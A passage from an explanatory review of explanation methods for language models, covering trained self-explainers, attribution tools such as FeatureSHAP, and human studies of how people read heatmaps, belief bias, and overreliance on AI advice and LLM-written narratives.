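A trained copy of each model explained that model better than the other model did, by 25 percentage points for Qwen and 7 for Llama. Li and colleagues interpret this as "privileged access", meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself more accurately than another model can.

The hint experiment can also be explained more simply. A trained copy of Qwen may do better than Llama because it can reproduce Qwen's answers, even without access to how the hint affected Qwen. Without the hint, Qwen just answers the question. The copy can answer the same question and predict a change if its answer differs from the hint, while Llama has to learn where Qwen's answers differ from its own. Li and colleagues note that the setting resembles earlier work on whether models can predict their own outputs.

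In another experiment, they replaced some of Qwen's activations with activations from a different text and trained explainers to predict the result. The trained Qwen explainer got the whole sentence right in 64.0% of cases and the trained Llama explainer in 54.1%. But a version of the Qwen explainer that never received the replacement activations reached 59.9%, so most of the trained Qwen explainer's success did not depend on receiving them.

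A correct prediction is useful to someone using the explanation, however the explainer arrives at it. How it arrives there matters more for whether the method would work elsewhere. The hint experiment used one type of hint, always placed after the question, with four possible answers, so it does not show that a trained explainer could predict how a chatbot's advice would change if a patient left out a symptom.

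Li and colleagues freeze the model being explained and train only the explainer, so when "Qwen explains Qwen", a modified copy describes the original. They point out that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, because training changes how the explainer itself responds. If a company replaced its chatbot with the trained copy, the explanations would still describe the original, and the company would have to measure again how well they fit the copy.

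*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models on example explanations built around the word that an attribution method ranks highest. The paper calls these examples "pseudo-faithful" because fully faithful explanations are not available. Any error in the ranking becomes part of the training data. CREDIT, a method from Zhou and colleagues, uses labels based on whether the supplied information changed the answer, as Li and colleagues do. It trains the model to acknowledge this influence in its final answer, and it substantially improved four open models. Training models to acknowledge the influence only in their reasoning did not work, because the acknowledgment did not carry over to the answer.

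### What a user can check

The designs differ in how much a user can verify without taking the tool's word for it:

| Design | What the user can check | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| TalkToModel and similar tools | whether the reply covers the right group or text, and what the model predicts for a changed input | the choice and accuracy of the attribution method |
| CafGa | the deletion and insertion curves, and the scores for a different division of the text | that the model's response to incomplete text is informative |
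| Unaided self-explanation | nothing in the reply itself | the whole reply |
| GPT-4o as attribution method | the masked predictions, if the developer provides them | how GPT-4o turned the predictions into scores |
| Trained explainer | a specific prediction, by removing the part and running the explained model | every prediction that nobody tests |

A trained explainer's statement, such as "Without the hint, the answer would change to C," is easy to test because it predicts a particular result. Testing matters because nearly 17% of the trained Qwen model's sentences about itself contained an error, and a wrong sentence looks just like a correct one. Li and colleagues write that users must always validate such reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

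Testing a single part of the input by removing it takes only one extra run if the original answer is available, which is about as much work as asking the explainer. The explainer is more useful when there are many parts to check, or for deciding which removals to run first.

The patient can try a rough version of this test with any chatbot by starting a new conversation and sending the same message without mentioning the medicine. A chatbot's answers vary randomly, so the patient should send each version several times before concluding that the medicine made the difference. A loan applicant usually can't run the bank's model, so the bank would have to run the test and show the applicant both results.

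## How people read attributions and whether they decide better

Readers can misjudge which words mattered even when an attribution is faithful to the model and the heatmap displays it accurately. Only colour strength is meant to convey importance in a heatmap, but readers also respond to a word's length, its meaning and the colours around it.

### Long words and dark neighbours

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, measured these influences with 50 crowdworkers. Each person saw 150 short sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded in red, and rated how important one word in each sentence had been to a model that judges sentiment, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers presented the shading as an explanation of the model, but it was random. A word's colour was unrelated to its length or meaning, so if longer words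 got higher ratings at the same colour strength, the difference came from the reader.

No rating is the correct one for a given shade of red, so Schuff and colleagues did not count errors. They fitted a statistical model to the ratings, which separates the effect of colour from the effects of other properties and allows for people who give high ratings to everything. Colour strength had by far the largest effect, so participants did read the heatmap roughly as intended. But several other properties also changed the ratings:

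- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell again. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which probably explains the rise.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- A word seemed less important if other words in the sentence were darker.
- Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings.
- Ratings drifted upwards over the 150 sentences.

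The effect of meaning suggests that some participants rated how much they themselves would have relied on each word, instead of how much the model did. One of them rated a red full stop 3 because they saw no reason why punctuation would matter. If a model does rely on punctuation, such a reader will disregard a faithful explanation.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and again found effects of word length, sentence length and the order of the sentences. In a third study, 60 people saw Integrated Gradients scores from a real sentiment classifier. Word length still affected the ratings, as did how a word's colour ranked against the others in its sentence.

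The third study also tested two other displays. One showed each score as a bar on a fixed scale, with the same area for every word, which removed the effect of word length. The other made a word darker if the statistical model predicted that readers would underestimate it and lighter if it predicted that they would overestimate it. This stopped the upward drift but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Most other effects remained with both displays. Bars are therefore a modest improvement for a short text, but a document of 2,000 tokens would need 2,000 bars.

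Neighbouring words also affect how people interpret a word's colour in a saliency explanation. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, collected ratings from 100 crowdworkers for words in 150 Wikipedia sentences. For 64 of them the colours were random, and for the other 36 they came from a real model's SHAP scores.

With random colours, the effect depended on whether the two words belonged together. In a common phrase such as "New York", a dark "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, which psychologists call assimilation. A darker neighbour outside the phrase made a word seem less important, which is called contrast. With SHAP scores, both effects reappeared, but they came from the word on the right within a phrase. A developer who wanted to correct for neighbouring words would therefore have to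 measure the effect again for each kind of explanation.

Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should keep scoring words individually. If a patient writes "chest pain" and the two words get different colours, readers may blend the colours anyway. Scoring the phrase as a unit at least gives them one colour to interpret.

### Predicting the right answer instead of the model's

Readers also bring their own views about the correct answer. Suppose someone argues that birds can't fly, because birds are animals and animals can't fly. The argument is logically valid, but people often call it invalid because they don't believe its conclusion. This tendency is called belief bias.

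Belief bias complicates tests of simulatability, in which people predict a model's output. If the model is usually right, participants can score well by ignoring the explanation and working out the correct answer themselves. To distinguish this from using the explanation, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, included a model that was usually wrong. They trained it to find a question's last word in a passage and return its first occurrence. For example, when asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, it would answer "recorded".

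The participants, 123 crowdworkers across all conditions, tried to select the words the model would choose as its answer. Some saw only the question and the passage, while others also saw the ten highest-scoring tokens highlighted. After each guess, they saw the model's actual answer, so they had a chance to work out the rule. The table shows how often they selected the model's answer and how often they selected the correct one, leaving out each person's first 15 questions:

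| Model | Highlights | Chose the model's answer | Chose the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | none | 16% | 48% |
| Poor | gradients | 69% | 6% |
| Poor | Integrated Gradients | 58% | 22% |
| Good | none | 45% | 46% |
| Good | gradients | 79% | 81% |
| Good | Integrated Gradients | 84% | 88% |

Without highlights, participants kept predicting that the model would answer correctly, even after seeing many of its mistakes, though it rarely did. They did this much less often with highlights. Some of the improvement may have come from highlights that fell on the answer itself, which participants could have copied without understanding the rule.

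The choice of model also changed which attribution method looked better. Integrated Gradients did better with the good model and plain gradients did better with the poor one, so anyone who tested only the good model would have recommended Integrated Gradients.

In a second experiment, 48 people saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the model they expected to perform better. When one model was good and the other very poor, they chose correctly 95% of the time with Integrated Gradients and 89% with gradients. When the weaker model was only moderately worse, they still chose correctly 85% of the time with gradients, but 52% with Integrated Gradients, which is about chance. In about half of their comments on Integrated Gradients in this comparison, participants called the highlighted words irrelevant. González and colleagues point out that those highlights may still have been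 more faithful, and that an engineer might have made better use of them.

Some researchers avoid belief bias by inventing a setting that nobody has prior beliefs about, such as recommending medicines to aliens. This isn't possible with patients or loan applicants, who will always have a view of what should have mattered.

### Liking, understanding, predicting and deciding

Studies of explanations often report that an explanation "helped". This can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others:

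| Outcome | A question that measures it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | "How helpful was this?" | whether the person understood it |
| Understanding it | "Did 'self-employed' count for or against the application?" | whether the score is faithful to the model |
| Predicting the model | "What will the model decide about this application?" | whether the model's decision is a good one |
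| Deciding better | "Should the bank approve this loan?" | whether the explanation was the reason, unless another group decides without it |

Good results on one outcome don't guarantee good results on another. In Feldhus and colleagues' study, readers of news articles found GPT-3.5's explanations easier to understand than heatmaps, but predicted the classifier's output slightly less accurately when using GPT-3.5's explanations. A nurse might correctly predict that a chatbot will tell a patient with chest pain to wait a week, but not notice that the advice is wrong.

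Much of the human evidence on attributions for generated text consists of ratings, which are the easiest outcome to collect. The evaluations of MExGen and CafGa relied largely on preferences and ratings, as did a more recent study of programmers.

### FeatureSHAP and its 37 raters

Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, present FeatureSHAP, which scores meaningful parts of a coding prompt instead of tokens. It works in four steps:

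1. A language model splits a written request into segments, such as the main task, a constraint or the expected output. If the input is program code, a parser splits it into statements.
2. The software removes different combinations of segments and has the explained model write a new answer each time.
3. A similarity measure compares each new answer with the original.
4. The software averages these similarities into a Shapley value for each segment.

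FeatureSHAP needs only the model's text output, so it also works with closed models. A prompt split into eight segments has only 256 combinations, so using larger segments keeps the number manageable. Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in the journal version of the paper that explanations take a few seconds and require less computation than token-level alternatives.

A programmer can use a low score for a segment to decide which part of the generated code to check. If the request includes a rule about capital letters and that segment scores close to zero, the model may have ignored the rule, or it may have been going to follow it even without the instruction.

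To test the scores, Vitale and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences into prompts, including one about zebras navigating caves by sonar. They kept only the cases in which the model's answer stayed exactly the same. The inserted sentence got an average score of 0.01 to 0.05, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 when scores were random. This is a sensible check, but keeping only those cases makes it easier to pass, because it guarantees that the inserted sentence has no effect when all the other segments are present, which is one of the combinations used to calculate its score.

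The survey had 37 participants from the researchers' academic network. About 70% were master's or doctoral students and 19% worked in industry, though the paper calls them practitioners. Each person rated six examples with highlighted segments on a scale of 1 to 5. For both writing and summarizing code, the median rating was 4 for faithfulness and for usefulness.

Participants rated faithfulness by saying whether they agreed that the darkest segments were the most important ones behind the model's output. They could only compare the highlights with their own judgment, so their ratings measure plausibility. If the model had ignored a requirement, a faithful explanation would give that requirement a low score, but a participant who considered it essential might rate the explanation as unfaithful.

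The usefulness ratings are weak for a different reason, because participants only estimated whether the highlights would help them accept, change or reject an answer, and the survey didn't record actual decisions. It also didn't compare the highlights with random ones or with no highlights. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but not the rest. Another expected to write a better prompt after seeing what the model had relied on. Both reactions are plausible, but the ratings can't show which is more common.

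### Accepting advice whether or not it is right

Studies of actual decisions are less encouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people solve tasks from three datasets with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not improve the result further. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

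An invented example shows how acceptance can rise without any change in accuracy. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 yes/no decisions:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 |
| With explanations | 75 of 80 | 7 of 20 | 82 |

The total is the same, but people accept three more errors. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance, and a single accuracy figure can hide it.

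The example also helps explain why some earlier studies were more positive. Bansal and colleagues note that those studies found improvements from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. Then people would do best to accept every AI recommendation, so an explanation can raise accuracy just by being persuasive.

Attributions may also make people less accurate. According to *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), participants in *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (Jesus and colleagues, 2021) were less accurate with LIME or SHAP explanations than with the raw data alone.

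### Narratives about 60 energy forecasts

Lukassen and colleagues tested whether well-written narratives of SHAP scores are also useful. The model being explained used decision trees, not a language model, to forecast a French household's weekly electricity consumption from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a narrative for 60 forecasts. In an earlier study, narratives by these two models had averaged 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for quality.

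The readers were also language models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 acted as judges, with instructions to behave like someone with a limited background in machine learning. They made 2,730 judgments in five experiments. In the comparisons below, the judges always saw the forecast's inputs and SHAP scores, and usually the forecaster's past error rates as well:

| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
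|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change with other inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier forecasts, with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize a normal input as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognize an altered input as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

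None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant. The drop from 41.7% to 39.2% doesn't show harm, because the judges apparently received the same information in the second experiment and did slightly better with the narrative. Their accuracy with the narrative differed by almost nine percentage points between the two experiments.

The error-size task may also have been too hard to reveal a benefit. The judges chose between four categories, and the error was "medium" for 29 of the 60 forecasts. Always answering "medium" would have been right 48.3% of the time, better than any result in the first two rows. If judges can't beat that rule with the available information, describing the information more clearly probably won't help much.

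In the second experiment, some judges read a narrative written for a different week. They were right 45.8% of the time, and their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.90, compared with 3.95 with the correct narrative and 3.81 with no narrative. The wrong narrative therefore raised confidence about two-thirds as much as the correct one. Both increases were small, and the one from the wrong narrative narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance ($p = 0.051$), but they suggest that much of the added confidence came from having an explanation rather than from its content.

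The clearest result is that judges recognized only half as many altered inputs with a narrative as without one. To create these inputs, Lukassen and colleagues replaced the consumption figures for the previous seven weeks with unusual values, very low in the cold months and very high in the warm months. They then ran the forecaster and SHAP again, had the language models write new narratives, and asked the judges to decide whether each forecast was reliable.

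The narratives could have this effect even if they report the scores accurately. SHAP explains how the forecaster arrived at its number from the inputs it received, whether or not those inputs are plausible, so a fluent account of the calculation can make an absurd forecast sound reasonable.

The instructions for the narratives may be part of the problem, because they asked the language model to explain how much readers could trust the forecast. One published narrative, for a normal week, said that readers could "reasonably trust" a forecast of 175 kWh and should allow for a margin of 25 kWh. The household used 208 kWh. The advice was based on the forecaster's average past error, which does not show whether a particular week is unusual. A narrative without this reassurance might have done less damage, but the experiment did not test one.

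It is unclear how much of this applies to people who read explanations of a chatbot's answers. Lukassen and colleagues think fluent text may sway people even more easily than it swayed the judges, but they did not test this with people. A person might also skim the narrative, or know from their own electricity bills that a figure is impossible. The forecaster had nine inputs with clear meanings, whereas a long prompt has thousands of tokens. The study is better evidence about how to test explanations than about how often they mislead people. It shows why a test needs unusual inputs, since the narratives looked harmless on normal ones.

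### Remedies for overreliance

Lukassen and colleagues suggest displaying a warning about unusual inputs separately, before the narrative, so that fluent text doesn't obscure it. They did not test this, but a simple rule that flags any value outside the past range would have caught all 60 of their altered inputs, while the judges caught 30% at best. The rule would have worked because they set the previous week's consumption in those inputs about 20% below the lowest value in the data or 20% above the highest, give or take 5 kWh.

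For text, such a check is much harder to build, because a prompt has no highest or lowest value. A developer could measure how much a message differs from those the chatbot has answered well, but the chatbot can still answer an unusual message well or an ordinary one badly. People also might not heed the warning, and they would probably learn to ignore it if it appeared too often.

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they see the AI's answer. For example, a nurse might record how urgent a case seems before seeing the chatbot's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), cited by Lukassen and colleagues, reports that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI advice. The study did not cover narratives written by language models, so the result may not carry over to them. The approach also works best for people who can form their own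 judgment, such as nurses. A patient who doesn't know which symptoms are urgent has little basis for an initial judgment.

Lukassen and colleagues also mention explanations that argue against the AI's answer. These would give readers a reason to doubt the answer, but a persuasive counterargument could lead them to reject good advice. The study did not test this remedy either.

Explanations sometimes increase overreliance, but they can also reduce it, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). An explanation seems more likely to help when it makes the answer quicker to check. The office worker who learns that the 18% comes from two amounts on page 14 can look them up and redo the calculation. A heatmap over the whole report would leave most of that work to the worker.

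A fair test of any of these remedies would divide people into groups that see no explanation, the correct explanation, or one written for another case. It would include both right and wrong answers and count separately how often people accept each. If the correct explanation helps no more than the one for another case, its content isn't helping people decide.
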